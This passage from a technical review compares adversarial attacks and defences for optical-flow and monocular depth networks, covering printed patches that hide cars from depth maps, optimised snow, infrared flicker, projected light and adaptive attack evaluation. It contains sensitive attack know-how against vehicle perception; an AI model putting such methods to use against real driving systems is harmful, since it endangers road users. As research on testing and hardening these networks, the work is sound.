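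Training with random noise does not work in the same way against optimised noise. Schmalfuss and colleagues cite FlowFormer, a transformer-based flow network whose training includes random noise. An L2 attack from their group's 2022 paper shifted its estimates by 14.68 pixels, more than those of any other network they tested.

The difference may come from how many variables the attacker can change. A snow attack adjusts at most ten numbers for each of 3,000 flakes, or about 30,000 variables. An attack on every colour value in two Sintel frames has about 2.7 million. Random snow can cover a fair share of the snow attacker's options, but random noise almost never resembles the pattern a gradient would produce.

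The networks also ranked differently in robustness to noise and to snow. FlowFormer was the most vulnerable to the L2 attack but the least affected by optimised snow, which moved its predictions by 7.10 pixels. FlowNet2's predictions moved by 11.77 pixels under the L2 attack and 16.83 under snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues explain that accurate networks assign a snowflake's motion to the flake itself, while coarser ones spread it over the surroundings. A network hardened with L∞ noise might therefore be no more robust to snow, but neither group tested a hardened network against both.

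Adversarial training could be extended to weather attacks by optimising snow against the network during training. This would take a lot of compute, because the attack would have to be repeated as the weights change, and attacking the Sintel test frames once can take several days on a data-centre GPU.

### Work since 2023

Since then, researchers have concentrated on measuring robustness to ordinary corruptions. *RobustSpring* (Oei et al., 2026) applies 20 kinds of noise, blur, weather and other degradation to Spring, a high-resolution dataset of rendered scenes, and finds that robustness varies widely with the type of corruption. The benchmark tests flow, stereo and scene-flow networks, but does not use their gradients to generate the corruptions.

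RoCo-Spring, a 2026 challenge, scores networks on clean and corrupted images together. *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow* (Chanda and Kumar, 2026) lists the results for several well-known networks. In these results, "shift" is the mean distance between a network's flow on clean frames and its flow on corrupted frames.

| Network | Clean EPE (pixels) | Shift under corruption (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
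| SEA-RAFT | 0.363 | 2.960 |
| GMFlow | 0.945 | 2.980 |
| RAFT | 1.476 | 5.640 |
| PWC-Net | 2.288 | 7.250 |
| SPyNet | 4.162 | 4.290 |

The challenge estimates the error on corrupted images by adding the two columns. If the corruption leaves the true motion unchanged, the actual error can't exceed this sum, by the same reasoning as for the depth networks. SEA-RAFT, a faster successor to RAFT, has the smallest values in both columns, but corruption still shifts its estimates by about eight times its clean error. SPyNet's clean error is nearly three times RAFT's, but its estimates shift less.

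Chanda and Kumar's own network uses features from two large, frozen pretrained models, DINOv2 for general images and Depth Anything V2 for depth. It had a clean EPE of 1.411 and a shift of 3.328. Changes in brightness moved its estimates by only 0.3 pixels, but rain moved them by 13.0, spatter by 10.1 and snow by 8.9. In 2022, Schrodi and colleagues found snow and frost among the most damaging corruptions, and much better backbones have not removed the problem. Falling rain has its own motion, which a flow network may reasonably estimate instead of the motion behind it.

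In *DA-Flow*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) also use pretrained features, taken from diffusion models that restore damaged images. They argue that such models already represent the damage but not how frames follow one another, which a flow network needs. They target blur, noise and compression in real video.

Published results on adversarially training flow networks against optimised perturbations still come mostly from Schrodi and colleagues' three networks, which all date from 2022 or earlier. There are no comparable results for SEA-RAFT, GMFlow or the networks with pretrained features.

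## Does training against bounded changes protect against printed patches?

For depth networks, training against faint noise protected about as well against a patch as training against strong changes to a few pixels. The comparison used only one patch attack, which was fairly weak. Schrodi and colleagues did not report how their adversarially trained flow networks performed against patches. They found instead that changing the architecture and training on ordinary images protected against patches.

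### What a patch can do that faint noise cannot

Noise with ε = 0.02 changes each pixel value by at most 5 of 255 steps. To work on a real car, such a pattern has to stay detectable after it is printed and a camera records it in daylight. If glare halves the contrast, the 5 steps shrink to 2 or 3, which camera noise can hide. A printed black-and-white edge that spans 200 steps would still span 100.

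Fine detail also blurs with distance. With the 720-pixel focal length used earlier, a patch covering a tenth of the back of a 1.8-metre-wide car spans 82 columns of the image at 5 metres but only 14 at 30 metres. The attacker therefore has to rely on coarse, high-contrast shapes.

Cheng and colleagues trained with an L0 bound, which allows such strong changes. But a patch is more restricted than an L0 perturbation because its pixels have to form one block. An L0 attacker can scatter the same number of pixels over whichever parts of the car affect the estimate most.

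In their tests, a patch covering the central tenth of the car shifted the original Monodepth2's estimates by 2.71 metres, less than half as much as an L0 attack on the same share of pixels. The patch shifted DepthHints' estimates by 0.70 metres, less than a quarter as much as the L0 attack. The difference comes partly from the shape of the altered area and partly from what each attack targets. The patch attack, which Mathew and colleagues published in 2020, is designed to disrupt the network's internal features, while the L0 attack directly increases the estimated distance.

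### How protection carried over between attacks on depth

The table gives the mean shift in estimated depth, in metres, under L0, L∞ and patch attacks. All columns except the last are for Monodepth2.

| Training signal | Perturbation in training | L0, 1/3 of pixels | L∞, ε = 0.1 | L∞, ε = 0.2 | Patch | Patch, DepthHints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | None | 9.99 | 11.68 | 17.10 | 2.71 | 0.70 |
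| Photometric error | L0 | 0.52 | 1.53 | 3.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Photometric error | L∞ | 4.32 | 1.38 | 3.81 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Pseudo-labels | L0 | 2.08 | 2.53 | 6.14 | 1.35 | 0.53 |
| Pseudo-labels | L∞ | 4.09 | 1.64 | 5.04 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Contrastive | L0 | 2.65 | 12.74 | 20.14 | 6.40 | 6.90 |
| Contrastive | L∞ | 1.75 | 2.66 | 3.97 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

With the photometric error, L0 training protected against L∞ attacks much better than L∞ training protected against L0 attacks. Under L∞ noise at ε = 0.1, the L0-trained network did only 0.15 metres worse than the network trained on that noise, and at ε = 0.2 it did slightly better. Under an L0 attack on a third of the pixels, the L∞-trained network's shift was eight times as large as the L0-trained network's. Cheng and colleagues explain that L0 training involves changes of any strength, so strong L∞ noise is closer to the changes the network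 was trained on.

The linear models discussed earlier suggest a further reason. Suppose one unit of a network adds up 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.01, and another adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1. Noise of 0.1 on every input can shift either sum by 1. An attacker who may change any 100 inputs by 1 can shift the first sum by 1 and the second by 10. L∞ training penalizes the total of the absolute weights, which is 10 for both units, so it does not favour the first. In linear regression it favours weights concentrated on a few inputs. Depth networks are not linear, but if L∞ training makes their estimates depend on fewer pixels, an L0 attacker can exploit that.

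A patch can exploit a network's sensitivity to a few pixels only if those pixels are adjacent, which may be why the L∞-trained networks were much more robust to patches than to L0 attacks.

L0 training with the photometric error also helped against L2 attacks. The strongest L2 attack shifted the original network's depth estimates by 13.0 metres and the hardened network's by 0.9 metres. On indoor scenes, L∞ noise at ε = 0.1 inside a central square shifted the estimates by 4.60 metres before hardening and 0.29 metres after.

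### What the patch results say about choosing L0

The patch test by Cheng and colleagues does not show that L0 training prepares a network for patches better than L∞ training does. With the photometric error, the two perturbations gave results within a centimetre of each other on both networks. With pseudo-labels and contrastive learning, L∞ training did better on both networks. L0 training with the contrastive signal raised the patch's effect on DepthHints from 0.70 metres to 6.90. Adding the contrastive loss to the photometric one raised the patch's effect on Monodepth2 from 0.39 metres to 0.76.

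The test may be too easy to separate the better methods. Blurring the car's picture, without any attack, shifted the original Monodepth2's estimates by 0.32 metres. Shifts of 0.39 and 0.40 metres under a patch are close to that, so there was little left to improve. Cheng and colleagues do not report a control with a patch of random noise, which would have shown how much of the remaining shift comes from covering part of the car with something unfamiliar.

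The results could differ for larger patches. Under L0 attacks, the L0-trained network's advantage grew from about threefold at a tenth of the pixels to eightfold at a third, but it is not known whether the same happens with a patch that covers a third of the car. For now, L0 training with the photometric error is a sensible default because it is only slightly less robust to noise and much more robust to strong, sparse changes. The patch results alone would justify L∞ training just as well.

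The results of L∞ training were less encouraging for image classifiers. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained a face recogniser with PGD and attacked it with patterned spectacle frames that covered 6.5 per cent of the image. The best version was less than 40 per cent accurate against strong attacks, and its accuracy on ordinary faces fell by about 20 percentage points to below 70 per cent. When stop signs were attacked with stickers, even the best PGD-trained network was less than 50 per cent accurate against the stronger attacks.

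Wu and colleagues found that these networks resisted the L∞ noise they had trained on much better, so the training had worked, but against a different kind of attack. They then trained classifiers on images containing a rectangle that the attacker could place anywhere and fill with any pattern. These classifiers were highly robust to both the frames and the stickers, although neither is a rectangle.

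The strength of the training noise may explain part of the difference from the depth results. Wu and colleagues used bounds of 4 and 8 steps out of 255, and training made no progress at 16 unless they raised the bound gradually. Cheng and colleagues used ε = 0.1, about 25 steps, though only on the pasted car. Noise that strong is closer to a printed pattern. The depth networks were also tested against a weaker patch, so a stronger one might expose the same mismatch.

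Later work on object detectors combines training against bounded changes with training against patches. *PBCAT* (2025) reports that L∞ training improves robustness to patches, while training on small patches alone gives poor protection against adversarial textures that cover a large area. Enlarging the training patch did not help, because training converged slowly and doubling the patch size made the detector much less robust. The method therefore trains on small patches together with bounded noise over the whole image. Something similar could suit depth networks, because an attacker might put a small sticker on a car or cover its entire rear.

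### A printed patch on a moving car

Cheng and colleagues also tested a printed patch on real roads. They used their 2022 attack, which computes a patch to make a vehicle disappear from the depth map, and attached the print to the back of a car. They filmed the car driving in various lighting conditions and on several types of road.

The patch opened a "hole" in the car in the original Monodepth2's depth map, an area where the estimated depth was wrong. The version hardened with L0 perturbations and the photometric error did not produce the hole. The evidence is still images and a video, with no error figures, so it is unclear how often the defence worked or how large the remaining errors were.

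As in the digital tests, a stable estimate can still be wrong, since it may show a car without a hole but at the wrong distance. Measuring the true distance in each frame, for instance with a laser rangefinder, would have shown whether the estimates were correct.

The images compare both networks on the same footage, so both faced the same printed patch. Cheng and colleagues do not show the road test for the L∞-trained network, so the test can't support the choice of L0.

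They argue that a network that withstands digital attacks will also withstand printed patches on the road, because changing light and viewing angles weaken a printed pattern. That is plausible for the pattern itself, but a road scene also contains things the digital tests left out, such as curved bodywork and reflections. The hardened network's estimates may be less accurate there even without a patch.

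### Why a small patch can spoil a whole flow field

In optical-flow networks, a patch covering 0.1 per cent of the image can spoil motion estimates far away from it. Ranjan and colleagues attributed this to the encoder-decoder design, in which a network shrinks the image to a small set of features and then expands them into a flow field. To look inside the networks, they fed in two identical copies of a random-noise image, so that the true flow was zero everywhere. In FlowNetC, the patch's influence had spread across the whole image by the end of the encoder, and the expanding layers then amplified it.

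Schrodi and colleagues disagree, citing FlowNetS as a counterexample. It is an encoder-decoder like FlowNetC but has no correlation layer, the component that compares features of the two frames to find matches. Optimised patches 102 pixels across, placed at the worst position, raised its EPE from 14.3 to 17.4 pixels, while FlowNetC's rose from 11.5 to 52.7. An encoder-decoder is therefore not necessarily vulnerable, although the decoder may make the damage worse.

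They also found that Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the input colours differently from the scaling used to train FlowNetC and FlowNet2. With a patch 153 pixels across, FlowNetC's worst-case EPE was 197 pixels under the wrong scaling and 52 under the correct one. The correction cut FlowNet2's worst case from 43.1 to 13.4 pixels, a little above its clean error of 10.1. FlowNetC remained vulnerable, so the main 2019 finding holds, but the earlier figures overstate the danger.

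A correlation layer multiplies the features at one point in the first frame with those at many points in the second. The largest product should mark where the point has moved. If a stationary patch has vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, shifts of 8, 16 or 24 pixels to either side match as well as the correct shift of zero, and so does any shift up or down. Later layers then receive a broad area of strong signals instead of a single peak, and they spread it into the surroundings, where it masks the true matches.

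This is a version of the aperture problem, a long-known difficulty in motion estimation. Someone who watches a moving striped surface through a small hole can't tell which stripe is which. The hole corresponds to the network's receptive field, the image area that influences one unit. In FlowNetC, this is only 31 by 31 pixels where the correlation layer begins. For about two thirds of the positions in the middle row of a disc 102 pixels across, a 31-pixel window lies entirely within the disc and contains only the pattern. RAFT's window is 106 pixels wide and PWC-Net's is 631, so every window centred anywhere on that disc also includes some unaltered image, which can resolve the ambiguity.

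Schrodi and colleagues tested the role of the correlation layer by swapping intermediate results. They pasted a patch of random noise into a frame pair, ran FlowNetC and saved the output of each component. Then they put an adversarial patch in the same place and overwrote one component's output with the saved version. With nothing overwritten, the adversarial patch gave an EPE of 25.95 pixels. Overwriting the correlation output reduced the EPE to 12.67. FlowNetC also sends features of the first frame around the correlation layer through a separate convolution, and overwriting the output of that convolution gave an EPE of 28.36.

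Replacing the features that enter the correlation layer lowered the EPE to 11.31, as expected, because this removes the patch from everything that follows. Schrodi and colleagues found better evidence that the problem starts in the correlation layer by comparing features with and without the attack. The maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of data are, rose from 0.25 before FlowNetC's correlation layer to 3.33 after it, but hardly changed in RAFT and PWC-Net.

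### Drawing a patch by hand

If repeating patterns cause the failure, an attacker should not need to optimise anything. Schrodi and colleagues tested this with the hand-drawn disc of thin black and white lines mentioned earlier. At the worst position, a disc 102 pixels across raised FlowNetC's EPE to 46.1 pixels. That increase was 84 per cent of the one caused by the optimised patch.

The pattern's details affected the error in ways that fit the explanation. Error rose steeply with the contrast between the stripes. Thin stripes did more harm than thick ones, and horizontal and vertical stripes did more harm than slanted ones. Other colour pairs also worked, though some were less effective than black and white.

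The table gives the EPE, in pixels, for this hand-drawn disc on KITTI 2015. The two attack columns give the average over images, one for a typical position of the disc and the other for the worst position.

| Network | Receptive field before matching | No patch | Median position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 31 | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 103 | 9.95 | 9.60 | 13.08 |
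| FlowNetS | No matching layer | 14.33 | 14.64 | 20.10 |
| PWC-Net | 631 | 12.55 | 12.02 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 106 | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 |
| RAFT, weakened on purpose | 31 | 6.33 | 7.03 | 19.12 |

Every network lost some accuracy when the disc was at its worst position, which was usually near fast-moving objects. An attacker would find this hard to exploit, because the worst position differs from one image to the next. At the median position, the disc harmed only the networks with a small receptive field, apart from a slight rise in error for FlowNetS.

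### Repairing FlowNetC without adversarial examples

Robust FlowNetC has a deeper encoder than the original. The original has one convolution at each of three resolutions, the first with a 7-by-7 kernel and the others with 5-by-5 kernels. Each convolution halves the resolution, so later kernels cover more of the input image, and the receptive field grows from 7 to 15 to 31 pixels. The new encoder has four convolutions at each resolution, all with 3-by-3 kernels except the very first, and its receptive field grows from 19 to 47 to 103 pixels.

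Schrodi and colleagues also replaced the training procedure with RAFT's, which uses a newer optimizer and more varied image augmentation. They trained on two synthetic datasets, FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D, without adversarial examples. The worst-case EPE with the hand-drawn disc fell from 46.12 to 13.08 pixels, and the clean EPE from 11.50 to 9.95.

A defence against a hand-drawn pattern might still fail against an optimised one, so more than 20 patches of each size were optimised against Robust FlowNetC, with various learning rates. Switching the attack loss to the squared error raised the worst-case EPE to only 12.54 pixels. Letting the patch move between frames as if it were attached to the scene raised the error to 13.60 for the 102-pixel patch. Part of that increase came from patches near the edge of the first frame that had disappeared by the second.

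Since both the architecture and the training procedure changed, the improvement could come from either. Schrodi and colleagues built further variants with receptive fields from 19 to 103 pixels and found that larger fields generally lowered the worst-case error. But the two variants with 5-by-5 kernels had higher errors than variants with similar receptive fields, so receptive field is not the only factor.

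Dilation, which spreads out the points that each convolution reads, also widens the receptive field without adding layers. It made FlowNetC more robust, but the variant with the widest spacing had a clean EPE of 18.81. That variant's worst-case error under an optimised patch was 23.4 pixels, almost the same as under a patch of random noise, so most of the error came from its loss of ordinary accuracy.

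They ran the reverse experiment on RAFT. Giving it FlowNetC's encoder raised the worst-case EPE with the hand-drawn disc from 8.69 to 10.50 pixels. Removing its context encoder, a second branch that reads only the first frame, raised it to 10.09. Both changes together raised it to 19.12, while the clean EPE barely changed. A small receptive field before matching is therefore much less dangerous when the network has another source of information about the scene. Even the weakened RAFT did far better than FlowNetC, which suggests that RAFT's repeated refinement of the estimate also limits the damage.

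Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), a different research group, later confirmed the main result in *Detection Defenses*. They optimised patches 100 pixels wide for each of seven networks and measured how far the estimated flow shifted outside the patch. The shift was 73.74 pixels for FlowNetC, 2.17 for PWC-Net, 1.78 for Robust FlowNetC, 0.57 for FlowFormer and 0.33 for RAFT. The accurate networks recognised the patch as a stationary object and estimated zero motion there, which left the surrounding flow intact.

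### Which remedy suits which task

In flow networks, the patch attack exploits an ambiguity in one specific step, and giving that step more context resolves it. Robust FlowNetC did not need examples of the attack, so its protection does not depend on whether the training patterns resemble the attacker's. It also became more accurate on clean images. By contrast, Schrodi and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning with L∞ noise made Robust FlowNetC's flow significantly worse on unaltered frames.

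A wide receptive field does not help against L∞ noise. RAFT and PWC-Net have one, and both failed badly under iterated noise attacks before adversarial fine-tuning. Defending against both threats would need the architectural change for patches and adversarial training for noise, but Schrodi and colleagues report no patch results for networks that had both.

Monocular depth networks have no matching step to repair. They estimate distance from the appearance of a single image, which a patch changes. More context might still help, for example if a network gave more weight to a car's outline and position on the road than to the texture of its tailgate. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor the classifier studies isolate this effect, so training on altered images is the only remedy supported by evidence for monocular depth.

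Stereo networks match two views, so the flow remedy may apply to them in part. The stereo patches that Liu and colleagues found to transfer best contain repeated blocks, which resemble the stripes that confuse FlowNetC. But the attacker in their study only needs to make the estimate wrong within the patch, where the network has the least unaltered image to rely on.

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker either can query the target network or has to work entirely on a substitute. They consider query access realistic because a hacker extracted the output of a Tesla's depth estimator in 2021, and an attacker could do the same with a car of the same model.

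### Attacks with light

Recent physical attacks use light instead of printed patterns. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with nine infrared lights fixed to a plastic plate, which moves along a track in front of a camera. People can't see the light, but many cameras record it because they lack a filter that blocks it. The attack brightens the plate in one frame and dims it in the next, which breaks the assumption that an object keeps its brightness as it moves.

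An attacker cannot compute a gradient for a lamp's effect on a camera image, so You et al. used a genetic algorithm. It tries many combinations of light intensities on the real equipment, keeps those that disturb the flow most and recombines them. This is too slow for a moving target, so they used the results to train a small network that computes the next set of intensities from the current one. In their comparison of the attack's three objectives, the attack weakened most when they left out the flicker between frames.

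They report two scores of their own instead of EPE. One of them approaches 1 when the estimated flow is blank, as if nothing were moving. For RAFT with 12 refinement steps, it was 0.82 without the attack and 0.92 with it. The high starting value makes the size of the effect hard to judge. The attack weakened as the plate moved faster, and the highest speed tested was 33 centimetres per second, about 1.2 kilometres per hour. The camera was never more than 1.2 metres away. The experiment shows that the method works in a laboratory, but not that it would hide a car in traffic.

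You et al. attacked RAFT and PWC-Net, both of which withstand patches well. A wide receptive field does not address this attack, because it changes the brightness of the whole object and uses no repeating pattern. They did not test any hardened networks. Training on random brightness changes that differ between the two frames would be a natural first defence, by analogy with the random-snow training that made RAFT more robust to optimised snow.

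In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues attacked depth estimation by projecting patterns of light onto objects. They tested each candidate pattern in the real scene, so the search accounted for the projector, the camera and any disturbances. The best patterns made parts of objects disappear from the estimated scene, much as the printed patch did on the road. The paper's summary of its experiments does not mention a hardened network. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) considers attacks through scratches on the camera lens rather than changes to the scene.

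Cheng and colleagues tested their hardened networks against one light-based attack, AdvLight, which simulates a laser beam across the image. It shifted the original Monodepth2's estimates by 0.51 metres and those of the three hardened versions by 0.49 to 0.51, so hardening made almost no difference. But the attack did little more harm than blurring the picture, so this test doesn't show how a hardened network would handle projected patterns as strong as those of Kusakabe and colleagues.

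## Do the gains survive an attacker who knows the defence?

Cheng and colleagues ran several more attacks on their hardened Monodepth2, and the gradient-based ones all did far less harm to it than to the original. So the training worked against attacks similar to those it used. An attacker who studies the defence first might do better, and the tests are weaker evidence about that. One attack was too short to find much, and the attack with the best reputation did less damage than plain PGD.

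### What knowledge of the defence adds

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete. The attacker uses everything known about the defence and is constrained only by the threat model (the agreed limits on what an attack may change). If the defender then modifies the defence, the attacker can adapt again. The three researchers tested such attacks on nine recent defences and circumvented six completely and one partially.

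Testing a defence with an adaptive attack does not guarantee a sound evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tuned to the defence.

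Adversarial training changes only a network's weights and, unlike many defences, adds no filter or random step for an attacker to get around. An attacker who computes gradients on the hardened weights is therefore already using the most obvious knowledge of the defence. The attacker could also use knowledge of what the training left out. Cheng and colleagues trained on one picture of a black SUV, 5 to 10 metres away, with a tenth of its pixels altered to make it look farther off. An attacker who had read their paper might choose a plain white van 20 metres away, since the photometric error gives little signal on evenly painted panels and at long distances. They tested other vehicles, which were less well protected, but not with attacks designed to exploit these gaps.

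### Building a fair test for a pixel-wise network

The loss can matter more than any other part of the attack. On the original Monodepth2, Zhao and colleagues optimised a patch covering about a ninth of a car. A squared-error loss on the pixels under the patch moved the car's estimated distance by 7.3 metres, and adding a second term for the rest of the car increased the shift to 19.2 metres. The second term grows exponentially with the gap between the estimate and the attacker's target, so its gradient is always steeper than that of the squared error, and the optimisation concentrates on the parts of the car that the patch doesn't cover.

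Their attack also optimises the patch's position and shape, using a smooth function to soften the patch's edges so that the gradient can move them. This helped less than the better loss did, since a rectangle left in its starting position already shifted the estimate by 16.5 metres. Optimised rectangles, slanted quadrilaterals and circles all produced shifts within a tenth of a metre of one another.

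In their simulated tests, Cheng and colleagues used a patch of similar area that moved the original Monodepth2's estimates by only 2.7 metres. The cars and scenes differ between the two studies, but a sevenfold gap suggests that the hardened networks were tested against a weak patch. The road test used a stronger patch from the Cheng group's 2022 attack, which moved the estimate by 7.2 metres in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

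An attacker also needs to search over step sizes and optimisers. Scheurer and colleagues tested two defences for flow networks that detect suspicious image regions and then smooth them or fill them in. They rebuilt the patch against each defence, using ten combinations of settings and four random seeds. The settings that did most harm to the undefended FlowNetC shifted its flow by 76.3 pixels. The same settings shifted the flow by 3.2 pixels when FlowNetC had the fill-in defence, an apparent reduction of 96 per cent. Another optimiser with a small step size raised the shift to 57.5 pixels, so the defence had removed only about a quarter of the damage. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, ran PGD with ten steps and the same step-size rule on every network.

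A depth attack can also pull an object nearer. Zhao and colleagues moved the network's estimate for one car from 6.8 metres to 5.1. They regard this as less dangerous than hiding the car, but it could make a vehicle brake for no reason. Errors in metres understate attacks that pull objects nearer. A car 10 metres away has an inverse depth of 0.1. Lowering that by 0.05 puts the car at 20 metres, an error of 10 metres, while raising it by 0.05 puts the car at 6.7 metres, an error of 3.3. Cheng and colleagues' stated goal was always to make the object look farther away.

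Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and keeping the worst result for each image. Suppose one attack moves the depth estimate by 0.5 metres in one image and 2 metres in another, and a second attack does the reverse. Each averages 1.25 metres, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image averages 2 metres.

### Larger perturbations and attacks without gradients

Cheng and colleagues attacked Monodepth2 with L2 versions of PGD at sizes 8, 16 and 24. If the picture of the car has 300 by 250 pixels, a size of 8 amounts to changing every colour value by about 4 out of 255, and a size of 24 by about 13. The original network's depth estimates shifted by 1.4 metres at size 8 and 13.0 metres at size 24, a ninefold rise for a threefold increase in size. The network trained with the photometric error and L0 perturbations shifted by 0.29, 0.60 and 0.93 metres at the three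 sizes, nearly in proportion to the size.

L∞ attacks on the same network show a similar pattern, with shifts of 0.82, 1.53 and 3.46 metres at ε = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A network that is nearly linear around each image would respond this way. At these sizes, the attacks found no sudden jump in the hardened network's errors.

They also tried the Square attack, which needs only the network's output. It changes random square blocks of the image and keeps each change that raises the loss. With 5,000 queries at ε = 0.1, it shifted the original network's estimates by 0.92 metres and the photometric network's by 0.42. Gradient attacks with the same bound had shifted the original network's estimates by more than 10 metres, over ten times as far as Square did, so Square's result on the photometric network is very weak evidence of robustness.

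Cheng and colleagues conclude that this black-box attack performs poorly on depth estimation, but the number of queries may be the reason. *BadPart* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by the same first author, attacked undefended depth and flow networks using only their outputs. The attack tries 20 random patterns of slight changes in a small square of a patch, then estimates the gradient by combining the patterns, weighted by how much each raised or lowered the error.

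On a single image, their patch covering 2 per cent of the picture shifted Monodepth2's estimates by 6.1 metres after 5,000 queries and 24.2 metres after 30,000. With up to a million queries, a random search closely related to Square produced a patch that caused an average error of 78 metres on new scenes, compared with 91 metres for a gradient-based attack. These patches could change pixels by any amount, and the errors cover only the patched area, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.92 metres. But they show that random search can work on depth networks if it runs long enough. The number of queries isn't prohibitive, since 50,000 queries to a Google service for portrait depth took less than four hours.

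### Attacks carried over from other networks

In another test, Cheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the car's pixels to fool one network and then tested the others on the result. The table gives the mean shift in metres. Where the source and target are the same network, the figure is from the direct attack in the main tests. The three hardened networks all trained on L0 perturbations.

| Network used to build the attack | Shift in original | Shift in photometric | Shift in pseudo-label | Shift in contrastive |
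|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
| Photometric | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Pseudo-label | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive | 2.65 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1.75 |

The direct attack, which builds a pattern from the target network's own gradients, did the most harm to the original, pseudo-label and contrastive networks. On the photometric network it shifted estimates by 0.25 metres, but patterns built on other networks shifted them by 0.22 to 0.29 metres. An attacker with full access could reuse the pattern from the pseudo-label network, so the worst case for this network is at least 0.29 metres.

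The simplest explanation is that the photometric network had hardly any weaknesses for these attacks to exploit. Blurring the car's picture alone shifted its estimates by 0.19 metres, so all four patterns were little worse than a harmless change. But the direct attack may also have stopped at a poor solution. To check, Cheng and colleagues could start from the pseudo-label network's pattern and keep optimising it with the photometric network's gradients. If the shift rose well above 0.29 metres, the original attack had missed a stronger pattern.

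They see it as a further sign of safety that patterns made by attacking the photometric network have little effect on other networks. But if the attack found little to exploit in the photometric network, its patterns would have little effect on other networks anyway. The photometric column is more relevant to a carmaker that keeps its weights secret, and the hardening held up well there.

### Why did the stronger attack do less damage?

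Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps, uses momentum, and when progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image it has found. This keeps a badly chosen step size from weakening the test, so APGD should usually do at least as much damage as ordinary PGD. The table compares the two on Monodepth2, again with shifts in metres. All the hardened networks trained on L0 perturbations.

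| Network | PGD, ε = 0.05 | APGD, ε = 0.05 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | APGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.74 | 5.56 | 11.68 | 10.22 |
| Photometric | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.53 | 0.93 |
| Pseudo-label | 1.29 | 1.61 | 2.53 | 3.28 |
| Contrastive | 6.61 | 2.71 | 12.74 | 4.58 |

APGD did more damage than PGD in only three of the eight comparisons. On the photometric network, it did about half as much damage as PGD at ε = 0.05 and 40 per cent less at ε = 0.1. Cheng and colleagues write that attacks with a bound of 0.1 cause errors of less than a metre on their hardened models, which is true of APGD but not of PGD.

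The random choice of test scenes is unlikely to explain the gap. In other experiments, the reported shifts for the photometric network under the same PGD attack were 1.533 and 1.539 metres, almost identical to the 1.53 metres in the main tests.

The two attacks may have used different losses. APGD's standard losses are for classifiers and need class scores, which a depth network doesn't have, and Cheng and colleagues don't say what they used instead. The share of pixels that stay within a factor of 1.25 of the clean estimate suggests the losses differed. At ε = 0.05, APGD shifted the original network's estimates farther on average than PGD did, yet it left 74 per cent of pixels within that range, while PGD left 56 per cent. APGD apparently changed the estimates at fewer pixels but by larger amounts, as a squared-error loss tends to do. The gap is larger for the contrastive network at ε =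 0.1, with 79 per cent of pixels within range under APGD and 24 per cent under PGD. If the loss explains these differences, neither attack is stronger in general, and a fair test would run both attacks with both losses.

APGD may also have had too few steps, but Cheng and colleagues don't report how many steps or restarts it used. APGD starts with large steps and can first halve their size after about a fifth of the run. If it ran for only ten steps, as the PGD attack did, it could still have been taking large steps near the end. A plot of error against the number of steps would show whether the error had levelled off under either attack.

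Random scenes could also interfere with APGD. The perturbations have to work at random distances and angles and in front of random streets. If the program draws new scenes at every step, the loss rises when the car is in a position that is easy to attack, even if the pattern hasn't improved. APGD compares losses to decide when to halve its step size and which image to keep, so it could shrink its steps too early or keep a pattern that scored well only because its scenes were easy. Testing every candidate on one fixed set of scenes would remove this problem. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient without comparing losses.

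A more worrying possibility is that the training has made the gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network equally robust. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a defence can do this by making the calculation non-differentiable or numerically unstable, by adding randomness, or by repeating a calculation so often that gradients vanish or explode. Hardening does not change Monodepth2's architecture or add randomness, so none of these obviously applies. The usual warning sign is that an attack without gradients does more damage than one with them. Square, which uses no gradients, did less damage, but it was too weak to settle the question. Cheng and colleagues transferred only L0 patterns, so they could still test whether L∞ noise generated on another network does more than 1.53 metres of damage.

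Each attack missed damage that the other found. On the pseudo-label network, APGD did 30 per cent more damage than PGD at ε = 0.1, so ten steps of PGD did not reach the worst case. The larger figure for each network is therefore the safer one to quote. At ε = 0.1, these figures are 11.68 metres for the original network, 1.53 for the photometric network, 3.28 for the pseudo-label network and 12.74 for the contrastive network. The photometric network still has by far the smallest shift, about half that of the pseudo-label network.

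### Patches of free shape on the hardened network

Zhao and colleagues report that their patches did less harm to the hardened Monodepth2 than to the original, but their only evidence is pictures. They don't make clear whether they re-optimised the patches for the hardened weights.

If they reused patches built on the original network, they ran a transfer test, and a patch built on the hardened network could do more harm. If they optimised the patches again on the hardened network, this is close to the adaptive test that the network needs, with a better loss and a free choice of place and shape, and some of the protection survived.

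The hardened network made considerable errors even on cars without a patch. If it misjudges an ordinary car by several metres, the attacker may not need a patch.

### Flow networks and an attack with momentum

Schrodi and colleagues hardened their flow networks with I-FGSM and were surprised that the networks also resisted MI-FGSM, which keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along its sign:

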